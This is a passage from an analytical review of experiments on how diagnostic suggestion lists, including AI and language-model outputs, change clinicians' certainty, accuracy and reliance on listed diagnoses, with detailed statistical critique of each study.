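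Doctors' certainty fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 points without one. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.154). The confidence interval runs from a fall 0.57 points larger with a list to one 0.09 points smaller, so a large effect is unlikely. Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with a list and 46.9% without, and they ordered almost the same number of tests either way. Neither difference was significant.

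When the two patients were analysed separately, the list significantly lowered certainty for the breathless patient (by 0.41 points, p = 0.013) but not for the patient with chest pain. This is weak evidence, because there was no prior reason to expect an effect for one patient and not the other. *Influences of a diagnostic decision aid on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, describes the effect on certainty in this experiment as statistically significant, but the published paper's analysis of both patients together does not support that.

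The study's design may have hidden part of the effect. Doctors who received the list with their first patient lost more certainty across the two patients than doctors who received it with their second (1.09 points against 0.63, p = 0.013). Seeing the list first may have made doctors more cautious about the next patient too, which would shrink the difference between cases with and without a list. Some doctors also complained that the lists were long and confusing.

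### Experiment 2: how doctors read neutral findings

For the second experiment, the researchers cut the lists to 12 suggestions and wrote cases that pointed more strongly to one diagnosis. They also gave 248 doctors the list only with their second case, so that it could not affect the first. As a result, the researchers could not separate any effect of the list from the effect of having already done one case.

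One patient had chest pain and the other constipation. Each case had a version suggesting a mild condition and a version suggesting a serious one. The conference poster *Presenting diagnostic alternatives early in the diagnostic process to reduce cognitive biases* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2021) shows part of the mild chest-pain case. David, 51, has had pain for a week, since he lifted a washing machine while helping his daughter move. Most doctors would suspect a strained muscle.

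Doctors gave a diagnosis and, for the second patient, then read the list. Next, they could request up to seven more pieces of information, all of which the researchers intended to be neutral. For instance, David's resting heart tracing was normal. Doctors rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each piece they requested supported their first diagnosis. If reading a list makes doctors doubt that diagnosis, these ratings should fall.

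They rose instead, from an average of 5.46 without a list to 5.82 with one (adjusted difference 0.367, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.66, p = 0.013). Certainty in the first diagnosis rose by almost the same amount with a list (0.42 points) as without one (0.40). Doctors requested slightly more information with a list (4.37 items against 4.16) and changed their diagnosis slightly less often (15% against 19%), but these differences were not significant. The number of alternative diagnoses they recorded also did not differ significantly.

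The higher support ratings are weak evidence of bias. They were one significant result among five outcomes, and would not meet the 0.01 threshold that a standard correction for five tests requires. Doctors may also have rated the findings higher because this was their second case. And the average covers only the items each doctor chose to request. In the angina version of the chest-pain case, doctors rated the item on self-treatment 2.94 on average and the item on pain intensity 6.05, so a small change in which items they requested could move the average even if they judged each item the same way.

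The findings were not entirely neutral either, because one of them, the absence of blood in the stool, is some evidence against bowel cancer and so reasonably favors irritable bowel syndrome. Among doctors who had given the expected diagnosis and had no list, the average support rating was 7.29 for irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 for cancer. A high rating is therefore not a bias in itself, although Kourtidis and colleagues use it to measure bias.

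### Experiment 3: a list without the likeliest diagnosis

Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that the list had reassured doctors. Most could find their own diagnosis on it and may have taken this as a sign that they were right. To test this, the researchers recruited 248 new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list, leaving 11 suggestions. Each doctor saw one patient and was shown the shortened list. The researchers compared these doctors with those in Experiment 2, keeping only responses whose first diagnosis was the expected one. That left 200 responses with no list, 191 with the full list and 190 with the shortened list.

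| Average result | No list | Full list | Shortened list | Shortened list vs no list | Shortened list vs full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in certainty about the first diagnosis | +0.27 | +0.51 | +0.29 | p = 0.889 | p = 0.119 |
| Pieces of information requested | 4.12 | 4.38 | 4.42 | p = 0.389 | p = 0.762 |
| Support seen in the findings | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 | p = 0.335 | p = 0.226 |
| Changed the first diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% | p = 0.769 | p = 0.018 |
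| Alternative diagnoses recorded | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.34 | p = 0.720 | p = 0.370 |

Only one of the ten comparisons was statistically significant. The odds of doctors changing their diagnosis were about twice as high with the shortened list as with the full list (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 4.03). If the ten comparisons were independent and all differences were due to chance, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 40%. The shortened list did no better on any measure than no list.

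The full list differed from the other two conditions on changes of diagnosis, certainty and support, each time in a direction consistent with reassurance. But only doctors with the full list were on their second patient. Doctors with no list were on their first, and doctors with the shortened list saw just one. Practice, fatigue or a wish to finish could therefore explain why the other two conditions look so alike. The wording differed too, since the shortened list came with an instruction to "also consider" its diagnoses. The researchers also recruited the doctors for Experiment 3 separately, so they did not randomly assign doctors to the full or shortened list.

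The published figures allow a rough check on the effect of order. If doctors were simply less willing to change their minds on a second patient, that should be true whatever their first diagnosis was. Doctors who had given the expected diagnosis changed it less often with the full list (9.4%) than without a list (18.0%). The other doctors changed theirs more often with the list, about 20 of 57 (35%) compared with about 12 of 48 (25%). The counts for this second group come from subtracting the responses in the table from the totals for Experiment 2.

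Reassurance would explain this contrast better than an effect of order alone would. But the contrast is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and come from rounded percentages, and some of the 57 doctors may also have found their own diagnosis on the list.

### When agreement is evidence

Doctors are sometimes right to be reassured when a list includes their diagnosis, since agreement can be evidence. But a list of 12 common causes of chest pain will include muscle strain for almost every patient like David, whether or not the patient has it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, so finding muscle strain on the list should hardly change the doctor's estimate. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the system returned only one or two diagnoses.

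The three experiments cannot show whether reassurance did any harm, because the additional findings did not settle whether doctors who kept the first diagnosis were wrong. A study of pathology professionals comes closer because their task had a correct answer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 of them to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate.

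The analysis covered cases in which both of the participant's estimates were wrong. When the AI's figure was close to the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the participant's final answer depended more on the AI's figure than on that first estimate (weights of 0.60 and 0.25). When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's figure was close and 3.24 when it was further away.

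These results fit false confirmation, in which an AI error reinforces a human one. However, some images may have looked easy but misled both the participant and the AI, which would produce both agreement and confidence. Selecting only cases with a wrong final answer also leaves out participants who corrected their mistake on the second look. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rosenbacke's experiment on recurring ear infections, in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had agreed with it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

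Agreement can also change confidence without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing AI output, mostly upward, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no second reading without AI, so rereading alone may account for some of the increase. Research on advice in general supports this pattern. In one experiment described in *What's the Difference?* (2026), people could adjust a bet on their own answer after seeing a partner's, and agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

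### Whether naming rivals lowered confidence

Comparing the shortened list with no list is the clearest test of support theory's prediction, because the shortened list named other diagnoses without supporting the doctor's own, and both groups of doctors were on their first patient. Certainty rose by 0.29 points with the shortened list and 0.27 points without a list. Given the spread of the ratings, the comparison could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.4 points, but probably not a much larger one.

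Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that the list had little effect on doctors' certainty because it was only moderate to begin with, at about 6 out of 10. But moderate initial certainty does not explain why the prediction failed. In the worked example in the previous section, the probability of a favored diagnosis fell from 57% to 44% when a list named the alternatives. If doctors treated the certainty scale as a probability, a fall of that size would be 1.3 points, far more than any of the three experiments found.

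A better explanation may be that the two groups of doctors answered different questions. The house officers in the 1995 abdominal-pain experiment had to divide 100% among all the entries on their list. The family doctors rated only their own diagnosis, after reading further information about the patient, and by then the alternatives were no longer named. If unpacking works by keeping a person's attention on each alternative during the judgment, its effect could easily have faded. The pets experiment, in which an atypical example lowered estimates only when the question named it, fits this account.

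The doctors had also written down their first diagnosis and how certain they were of it before they saw any suggestions. Kourtidis and colleagues think the first rating may have anchored the second, and the average change was less than one point in all three experiments. Doctors in the earlier trials who read the list at the start had not yet committed to a diagnosis, and they had more opportunity to use the list. In the online trials they asked an average of 19 questions per case, during sessions lasting about three hours. Doctors in the 2022 experiments received a £10 voucher, took 10 to 16 minutes on average and were offered at most seven pieces of further information.

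The results show that doctors can read a dozen or more alternative diagnoses and feel about as certain as before. They don't rule out that naming alternatives changes the probabilities doctors assign.

### Doctors who were certain from the start

Doctors' initial certainty predicted what they did next far more reliably than the list did. In Experiment 2, each additional point of certainty was associated with 8% fewer requests for information, 5% fewer alternative diagnoses, 32% lower odds of changing the first diagnosis, and support ratings about half a point higher. Each point was associated with 20% lower odds of a change in Experiment 1 and about 37% lower odds in Experiment 3, although the Experiment 3 analysis reuses responses from Experiment 2.

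These differences add up over several points. If a doctor who starts at 5 out of 10 has a 25% chance of changing the diagnosis, a doctor who starts at 8 would have a chance of just under 10%, by the Experiment 2 estimate.

Kourtidis and colleagues conclude that reducing doctors' certainty might improve their reasoning. That goes further than the data support, because the study did not experimentally vary how certain doctors were. A doctor may be certain because the case is clear, and a clear case needs less investigation. The link with support ratings may also arise partly because some doctors choose high numbers on any scale.

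Whether confident doctors are right to stop early depends on how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, using data from two of the earlier trials. Doctors in the UK online trial were right more often when they were more confident. In the trial with actors, which was closer to real practice, confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

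## Lists that leave out the correct diagnosis

Two randomized experiments from 2021 used cases with a known correct diagnosis and controlled whether the list included it, unlike the 2022 family-doctor experiments. One gave medical students a checklist, and the other gave hospital physicians the output of an AI system. Both measured accuracy, and the first also recorded confidence, but neither collected probability estimates.

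### A checklist with and without the answer

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. After watching a 30-second video of each patient, students could open any of 30 test results, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart, before giving one final diagnosis. They had no time limit.

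A control group of 30 students received no further instructions. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 did the same, but also had an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. For half of these students, the list included the correct diagnoses for cases 1 to 3 only, and for the other half, it included those for cases 4 to 6 only. The researchers warned them that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

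Each patient appeared about equally often with and without the correct diagnosis on the list, so this design separates the effect of omitting the diagnosis from the effect of case difficulty. Real AI systems tend to miss the correct diagnosis in hard cases, which makes the two effects difficult to tell apart.

| Average result | Control group | Wrote down diagnoses, no list | List without the answer | List with the answer |
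|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Correct diagnosis among those written down | not recorded | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Test results opened | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

After adjustment for case difficulty, a list that included the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A list that omitted it lowered adjusted accuracy by 3 points, but the interval ran from 15 points lower to 9 points higher, so the incomplete list may have done no harm or substantial harm.

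Students who wrote down their diagnoses without a list are a better comparison than the control group, because the control group did not have to write anything down. Accuracy was 10 points lower with the incomplete list than among these students. The paper does not test this difference, and with only 87 answers from 29 students, it could easily be due to chance.

If the loss is real, forgetting probably did not cause it. Students with the incomplete list wrote down the correct diagnosis almost as often as students with no list (66% against 69%). But when they had written it down, they chose it less often, in about 65% of cases compared with 77%. (This assumes that students wrote down every diagnosis they finally chose.) They may have treated a diagnosis's absence from the list as a reason to doubt it, despite the warning, which would fit the credibility explanation from the car-fault experiments.

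### Confidence with an incomplete list

Students with a list were about 10 points more confident than the control group, whether or not the list contained the correct diagnosis (10.1 points without it and 10.4 with it, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the student was right). Students who wrote down diagnoses without a list were 5.9 points more confident than the control group, although that difference was not statistically significant. Subtracting those 5.9 points leaves an increase of 4 or 5 points from the list itself.

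Students rated their confidence on a scale from least to highest, not as a probability, but reading the ratings as percentages gives a rough picture of calibration. The control group was overconfident by 10 points (59% confidence against 49% accuracy). When the list included the correct diagnosis, students were slightly underconfident (73% against 75%), and when it did not, they were overconfident by 25 points (68% against 43%).

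Students could not know whether a given patient's list included the correct diagnosis, so their confidence should also be judged across both kinds of case. Overall, confidence averaged about 71 and accuracy 59%, a gap of 12 points, which is hardly worse than the control group's. The average rise in confidence was therefore about right for lists that included the correct diagnosis half of the time. But confidence rose almost as much when the correct diagnosis was missing as when it was listed, and a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

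Kämmer and colleagues also calculated a self-monitoring index, which is a student's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. A higher index means the student is better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It averaged 10.6 in the control group, 17.0 for students who wrote down diagnoses without a list, 10.2 with an incomplete list and 3.2 with a complete one. None of the differences was statistically significant. The index can only be calculated for a student with at least one right and one wrong answer, and each student had only three cases of each list type, so the averages for incomplete and complete lists come from 22 and 17 students.

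Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a trial with a language model, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. They had 34 students in Marburg diagnose three written cases with ordinary resources, mostly web searches, and then again with five suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, each with a likelihood and a short explanation.

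Students who used the model were much more accurate (77.5%) than a control group without it (32.4%). Their confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, which on average was close to their accuracy. More confident students were right more often before they used the model but not afterward, though the evidence for this change is weak because the confidence interval for the second estimate includes the first.

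In one of the three cases, the patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, but the model's first suggestion in 67.6% of conversations was juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. Across all three cases, the correct diagnosis came first in 71.6% of the model's lists and appeared anywhere in 72.5%, so when the first suggestion was wrong, the list nearly always left out the correct diagnosis. The share of students who chose rheumatoid arthritis fell from 73.5% to 52.9% after they consulted the model, and the number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis rose from one to 13. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

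### Physicians with an AI system's ten suggestions

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) tested 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The physicians read 16 cases based on real patients whom another hospital had admitted within a day of an outpatient visit. Each case included the patient's vital signs and a history that an AI system had written after questioning the patient. Half the physicians also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. All the physicians had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if any of them was right.

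The researchers chose eight of the cases because the AI's list left out the correct diagnosis. Most of the missing diagnoses were common. The list left out pneumonia for a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough, and a collapsed lung for a 30-year-old woman with chest pain.

| | With AI list | Without AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 16 cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, answer on the AI's list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
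| Accuracy, answer missing from it | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Physicians' diagnoses that matched the AI's, all cases | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Physicians' diagnoses that matched the AI's, answer missing | 56.1% | 39.9% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but they suggest that the list helped when it included the correct diagnosis and hurt when it did not, and so made almost no difference overall.

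The cases where the AI's list left out the correct diagnosis were also harder without AI. Physicians who never saw a list were 34 percentage points less accurate on them than on the other cases. The paper reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 7.68 times as high when the list contained it, and concludes that better AI would make physicians more accurate. But half of the responses in that calculation came from physicians who didn't see the list, so much of the difference must come from how hard the cases were.

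The AI-written history may also have made diagnosis harder. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a later study using cases from the same hospital, describes how the hospital's software asks each patient about 20 questions, chosen partly based on earlier answers. If the software did not ask the question that would have pointed to the diagnosis, both groups of physicians would have lacked that clue.

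### Fewer diagnoses from outside the list

The overlap figures in the table come from a second analysis of the same data, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it tests more directly whether physicians neglect unlisted diagnoses. The list raised the overlap with the AI's diagnoses by 15 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 21), and by more for the physicians' lower-ranked diagnoses:

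| Physician's diagnosis | Matched the AI's, with list | Matched the AI's, without list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 80.1% | 69.9% | 10 points |
| Ranked second | 67.1% | 49.4% | 18 points |
| Ranked third | 61.7% | 43.1% | 19 points |

Physicians may have settled on their leading diagnosis from the history and used the AI's list to fill the remaining places in their differential. Those places matter because a physician would put a less likely but dangerous alternative there.

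In the eight cases where the list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians with the list wrote down 107 diagnoses that were not on it (about 1.2 per case), while physicians without the list wrote down 149 (about 1.7 per case). Both groups wrote almost the same number of diagnoses in total (244 and 248), so listed diagnoses had replaced unlisted ones. This was partly unavoidable because the answer sheet had only three spaces. The Berlin students could write as many diagnoses as they liked, and those whose list left out the correct diagnosis wrote it down nearly as often as students without a list.

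Some of the shift was also reasonable, because appearing on the AI's list was modest evidence for a diagnosis, even though half of the lists lacked the correct one. Among the diagnoses given by physicians who never saw the list, those that were also on it were correct about 24% of the time (65 of 267), compared with about 16% (34 of 218) for the rest.

Over all 16 cases, physicians with the list wrote 77 more listed diagnoses and 72 fewer unlisted ones than physicians without it. They gained nine correct answers and lost seven. (These counts use the paper's totals, which differ by one from its breakdown of the cases.)

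The overlap between physicians' diagnoses and the AI-generated list fell from 84% when the list contained the correct diagnosis to 56% when it did not. Harada and colleagues suggest that physicians could therefore tell to some degree when the list was wrong. But the overlap fell just as much, from 71% to 40%, among physicians who had not seen the list, so the comparison gives no sign that physicians could recognize an incomplete list. A later trial tested this more directly by asking physicians whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

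### Two kinds of error, counted without a baseline

Harada and colleagues count an omission error when the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list but the physician did not write it down. In automation research, the term usually means nearly the opposite. By their definition, physicians with the list made 14 omission errors in 88 answers (15.9%).

This figure is the share of wrong answers in the eight cases where the list contained the correct diagnosis. Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses more often, in 27.3% of answers, so the figure is not evidence that the list did harm. Omission errors in the usual sense would be the missed diagnoses in the other eight cases. In those cases, physicians missed the diagnosis in 69.3% of answers with the list and 61.4% without it.

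The researchers counted a commission error when every diagnosis a physician wrote down was a wrong one from the AI's list. This happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). An answer with even one diagnosis from outside the list, right or wrong, did not count as an error of this kind. The researchers counted these errors only among physicians who saw the list, so there is no way to know how often they would have made the same mistakes without it.

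Cusacovich and colleagues could measure how often Spanish family doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions, because the AI also ran in the background of unassisted consultations. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestions and 38.8% where they were hidden. This 17-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 37 points). On these estimates, more than two-thirds of the matches that look like copying would have happened anyway, because doctors and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

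### Experience and trust

Interns, who were in their first two years after medical school, made commission errors in 25.0% of answers. The rate was 12.5% for residents, who were training in a specialty, and 9.4% for attending physicians, who had finished that training. In the overlap analysis, the list also had a larger effect on less experienced doctors, raising the match with the AI's diagnoses by 27 points for interns, 15 for residents and 7 for attending physicians. The increase for attending physicians was not statistically significant.

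The list also had a larger effect on physicians who said they trusted the AI. It raised their overlap from 55.0% to 78.0%, while overlap among those who did not trust it rose from 55.2% to 60.8%. Commission errors made up 19.8% of answers from physicians who trusted the AI and 8.8% from those who did not. After adjustment for sex and experience, however, trust no longer predicted commission errors (odds ratio 1.03).

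These subgroups are so small that one or two unusual people could have produced any of the subgroup results. Only 11 physicians saw the list, and three of them were interns. In the adjusted analysis, men had about six times the odds of a commission error that women had, but this compares seven men with four women. The analysis also treated each physician's 16 answers as independent.

Experience may also have affected how physicians used the list. Most interns said they looked at it soon after reading the case, while most of the other physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses first. Relying on the list did not clearly make the interns less accurate. They were correct in 47.9% of answers with it and 37.5% without it (p = 0.49).

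### Why unlisted diagnoses might lose out

One possible reason is that physicians can notice and consider a diagnosis on the screen more easily than one they have to think of themselves. *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* found that physicians who had diagnosed a similar case came up with the same diagnosis earlier and more often in a new case. In Berlin, students with the correct diagnosis on their list ranked it higher than students without a list did (average position 2.0 against 2.6). Making some diagnoses more prominent could push others out of a shortlist of three or four, even if no one forgets them.

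Neither experiment supports the idea that physicians also stop searching early because the list seems to cover the possibilities. Berlin students opened about as many test results with a list as without one, and they took longest when the list left out the correct diagnosis. In Japan, physicians took a median of 103 seconds per case with the list and 90 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Time is a weak measure of searching because some of it went on reading the list. The number of test results opened is more informative, but opening one took the students only a click, whereas tests on real patients take time and money.

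The third possibility is a memory effect called part-list cuing, in which being reminded of some members of a set makes the others harder to recall. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, and those who see part of it as a hint during recall remember fewer of the remaining words than those who get no hint. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples with 5,605 participants and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. The effect did not depend significantly on how many words the hint contained, so a shorter list of diagnoses would not necessarily avoid it.

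Psychologists disagree about the cause. The hint may disrupt the order in which a person would naturally recall the items, in which case removing it should restore their memory. Or people may suppress the other items while processing the hint, so that those items stay hard to recall after it is removed. Memory recovered once the hint was removed in some experiments but not in others. The answer would determine whether closing the AI's window is enough for a clinician to recall the missing diagnoses.

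It is uncertain whether the effect applies to medical knowledge. Pepe and colleagues found that it was weaker when more time had passed between learning and recall, and physicians learned most diseases years ago. Results for general knowledge are mixed. Hints made celebrities' names harder to recall, but one study found an effect for the names of US states and another did not. Hints helped people recall some other kinds of knowledge.

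No published experiment appears to have tested part-list cuing with clinicians making a diagnosis. The closest is *Part-set cuing in option generation* (2009), in which people came up with options for a decision. They did worse after seeing some possible options, and the follow-up experiments were compatible with suppression.

The Berlin experiment tests this indirectly, because part-list cuing should have made students less likely to write down a diagnosis missing from their list. The drop was only 3 points, or 1 after adjustment, although the confidence interval extends to a drop of 12. These students were choosing among textbook causes of breathlessness, and a rare disease might be easier to overlook.

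### Sample size, time pressure and coverage

Both experiments were too small to measure the harm from leaving out the correct diagnosis. Harada and colleagues planned for enough answers to detect a 15-point difference across all 16 cases. The cases with a missing diagnosis supplied only half of those answers, so for them the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Combining the unadjusted results of the two experiments gives a loss of about 7 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 16-point loss to a 3-point gain. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation ignores that each participant gave several answers.

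The two-minute limit makes the Japanese result harder to apply to ordinary practice. Physicians with the list had ten more entries to read in the same time, which left less time for their own ideas. This alone could explain some of the missing diagnoses, even if the list did not change how likely the physicians thought them. The physicians also could not question or examine the patient, which might have brought an unlisted diagnosis to mind. The researchers expect physicians to use such systems by glancing at an AI-written history just before a patient comes in, and the time limit is less artificial in that setting.

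The overall effect of a list depends on its coverage. If a list raises accuracy by G points when it contains the answer and lowers it by L points when it does not, the gains and losses cancel out when

coverage = L / (G + L)

In the unadjusted Berlin figures, the gain from a list that includes the correct diagnosis is 26 points and the loss from one that omits it is 6, so lists would break even at a coverage of about 19%. In the Japanese figures, the gain is 11.4 points and the loss is 7.9, so the break-even coverage is about 41%. Both estimates are very uncertain because the losses may be zero. But they show why the Japanese list, with 50% coverage, could change so many of the physicians' diagnoses and leave their accuracy almost the same.

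The 50% figure is close to what the system achieves in practice. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports that the AI's ten suggestions included the final diagnosis for 45.1% of 381 patients at the hospital that supplied the cases, with no clear improvement over three years. Newer systems do better on some cases. The language model described in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* included the correct diagnosis in its list for 59.1% of difficult published cases.

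Evidence that low coverage leads to errors in real care is still lacking. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined the same type of system in practice and also found the correct diagnosis on only half of the system's lists. Diagnostic errors were twice as common when the list included the correct diagnosis as when it did not. This is the opposite of what the experiments suggest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lists were also not randomly assigned, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

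Average coverage can also hide low coverage for the patients at most risk. At the hospital that supplied the cases, coverage was below 30% for patients with uncommon diseases or unusual presentations, which is under the break-even point from the Japanese experiment. Physicians are most likely to want a second opinion on these patients.

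## Language-model lists in reader studies and with real patients

How much a diagnosis's absence from a list should lower its probability depends on coverage, which is how often such lists include the correct diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* measured coverage on 302 case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and also tested how physicians used the lists. In these conferences, an expert reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, and the report ends with the confirmed diagnosis.

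### Case conferences with search or a language model

Twenty US specialists in internal medicine read the cases without the diagnosis. Each case went to two physicians with similar experience, who each listed three to ten possibilities and then revised the list with help. One could use search engines and standard references, and the other could also question AMIE, a language model built on Google's PaLM 2 and trained further on medical text. A specialist who had read the full report then judged the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

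| | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% | 6.4 |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% | 6.9 |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% | 7.6 |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% | 10 |

AMIE's lists were longer than the physicians', but its coverage was still higher, at 59.4%, when the researchers cut each list to the length of the physician's list for the same case. AMIE worked from the text alone, while the physicians could also see images and tables.

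Physicians' lists improved by about 21 percentage points with AMIE and about 8 with search, but the final figures are only 7 points apart because the AMIE lists started out worse. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 with search. The final totals imply that 94 lists contained the correct diagnosis before AMIE and 109 did before search. However, a weaker starting list also leaves more room for improvement.

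AMIE's advantage over search was mostly in breadth. Physicians using AMIE wrote longer lists, and the specialists more often judged that these lists contained every reasonable candidate. But physicians using search ranked the correct diagnosis first almost as often as those using AMIE.

When physicians had listed a correct diagnosis before getting help, they dropped it 12% of the time after using AMIE and 11% of the time after using search. This is no sign that an AI list crowds out physicians' own ideas more than search does, perhaps because they could list ten diagnoses, while the Japanese physicians in the 2021 experiment could list three. However, these figures combine all cases, and crowding out would mainly do harm where AMIE's own list lacked the correct diagnosis.

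Physicians using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, so they must have left out some of its correct suggestions. In interviews, they said they tended to stay with their first list, that their follow-up questions could steer the model toward wrong answers, and that they wanted it to flag uncertain answers.

Coverage also differed between internal medicine (61.6%) and the 33 pediatric cases (45.5%). In the pediatric cases, physicians with AMIE had the correct diagnosis on their lists slightly less often (30.3%) than those with search (33.3%). With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance, but low coverage would be expected to produce it.

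These figures may not apply in an ordinary clinic. Case conferences summarize difficult cases in enough detail for a specialist to solve them, but a doctor meeting a new patient has no such summary. Most patients also have more common diseases than the ones in these conferences.

### GPT-4 in 2023

An earlier trial found almost no benefit from a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the other half had only those resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

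The score measured reasoning as well as diagnostic accuracy. For each case, physicians named three diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Plausible diagnoses earned up to three points, the final diagnosis up to two, and the findings for and against up to twelve. This gives a model that writes thorough explanations an advantage over a physician with limited time. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own.

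The odds of a better final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Because the trial limited participants to three diagnoses, it could not have shown the kind of broadening that AMIE produced. Later trials with GPT-4o, including those with the Marburg students and the Spanish family doctors, found that more participants reached or listed the correct diagnosis.

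### Scoring the whole differential

Coverage measures only whether a list includes the correct diagnosis, but a good differential should also include the other conditions a clinician needs to rule out. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 language models and 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, from the differential through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment, with select-all-that-apply questions at each stage. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched the answers to the options.

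A model failed a question unless its answer included every correct option and no incorrect ones. By this rule, failure rates for differentials were often above 80%. Yet the models' accuracy across all stages was between 81% and 90%, so the accuracy measure must give credit for partly correct answers.

The two results are compatible. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. A differential also counts as a failure if it contains the patient's disease and every dangerous alternative but includes one condition marked wrong in the answer key.

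Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that all the models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. That claim is stronger than "often", and the article leaves out the scoring rule. A reader could easily conclude that four in five AI lists lack the right diagnosis, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

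The models did much better on final diagnoses. Every model got them right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers work. The gap is partly due to the format, since a question with fewer correct options is easier to answer perfectly. But differentials also scored about 21 points lower than final diagnoses in the statistical analysis of accuracy, which allows partial credit. The models therefore seem to be weaker at differentials, the stage where a clinician is most likely to want a list.

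Rao and colleagues suggest that language models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a model that named too many conditions would fail just as often as one that named too few. The difference matters to clinicians because an extra entry takes time and perhaps a test to rule out, while an omission may lead them to discount a disease the patient has.

Testing ended in December 2025, and the newest models included were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers switched off web search and, where a model had one, the reasoning setting, so the results probably understate what the models can do in normal use. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher than the others. The study did not include physicians, so it does not show whether they would do better under the same rule.

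### The same patient in different words

Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, studied how the wording of a question changes a language model's differential. They gave several leading models real questions that patients had sent to an online medical service, then asked each question again, rewritten as a neutral medical description with the same clinical content.

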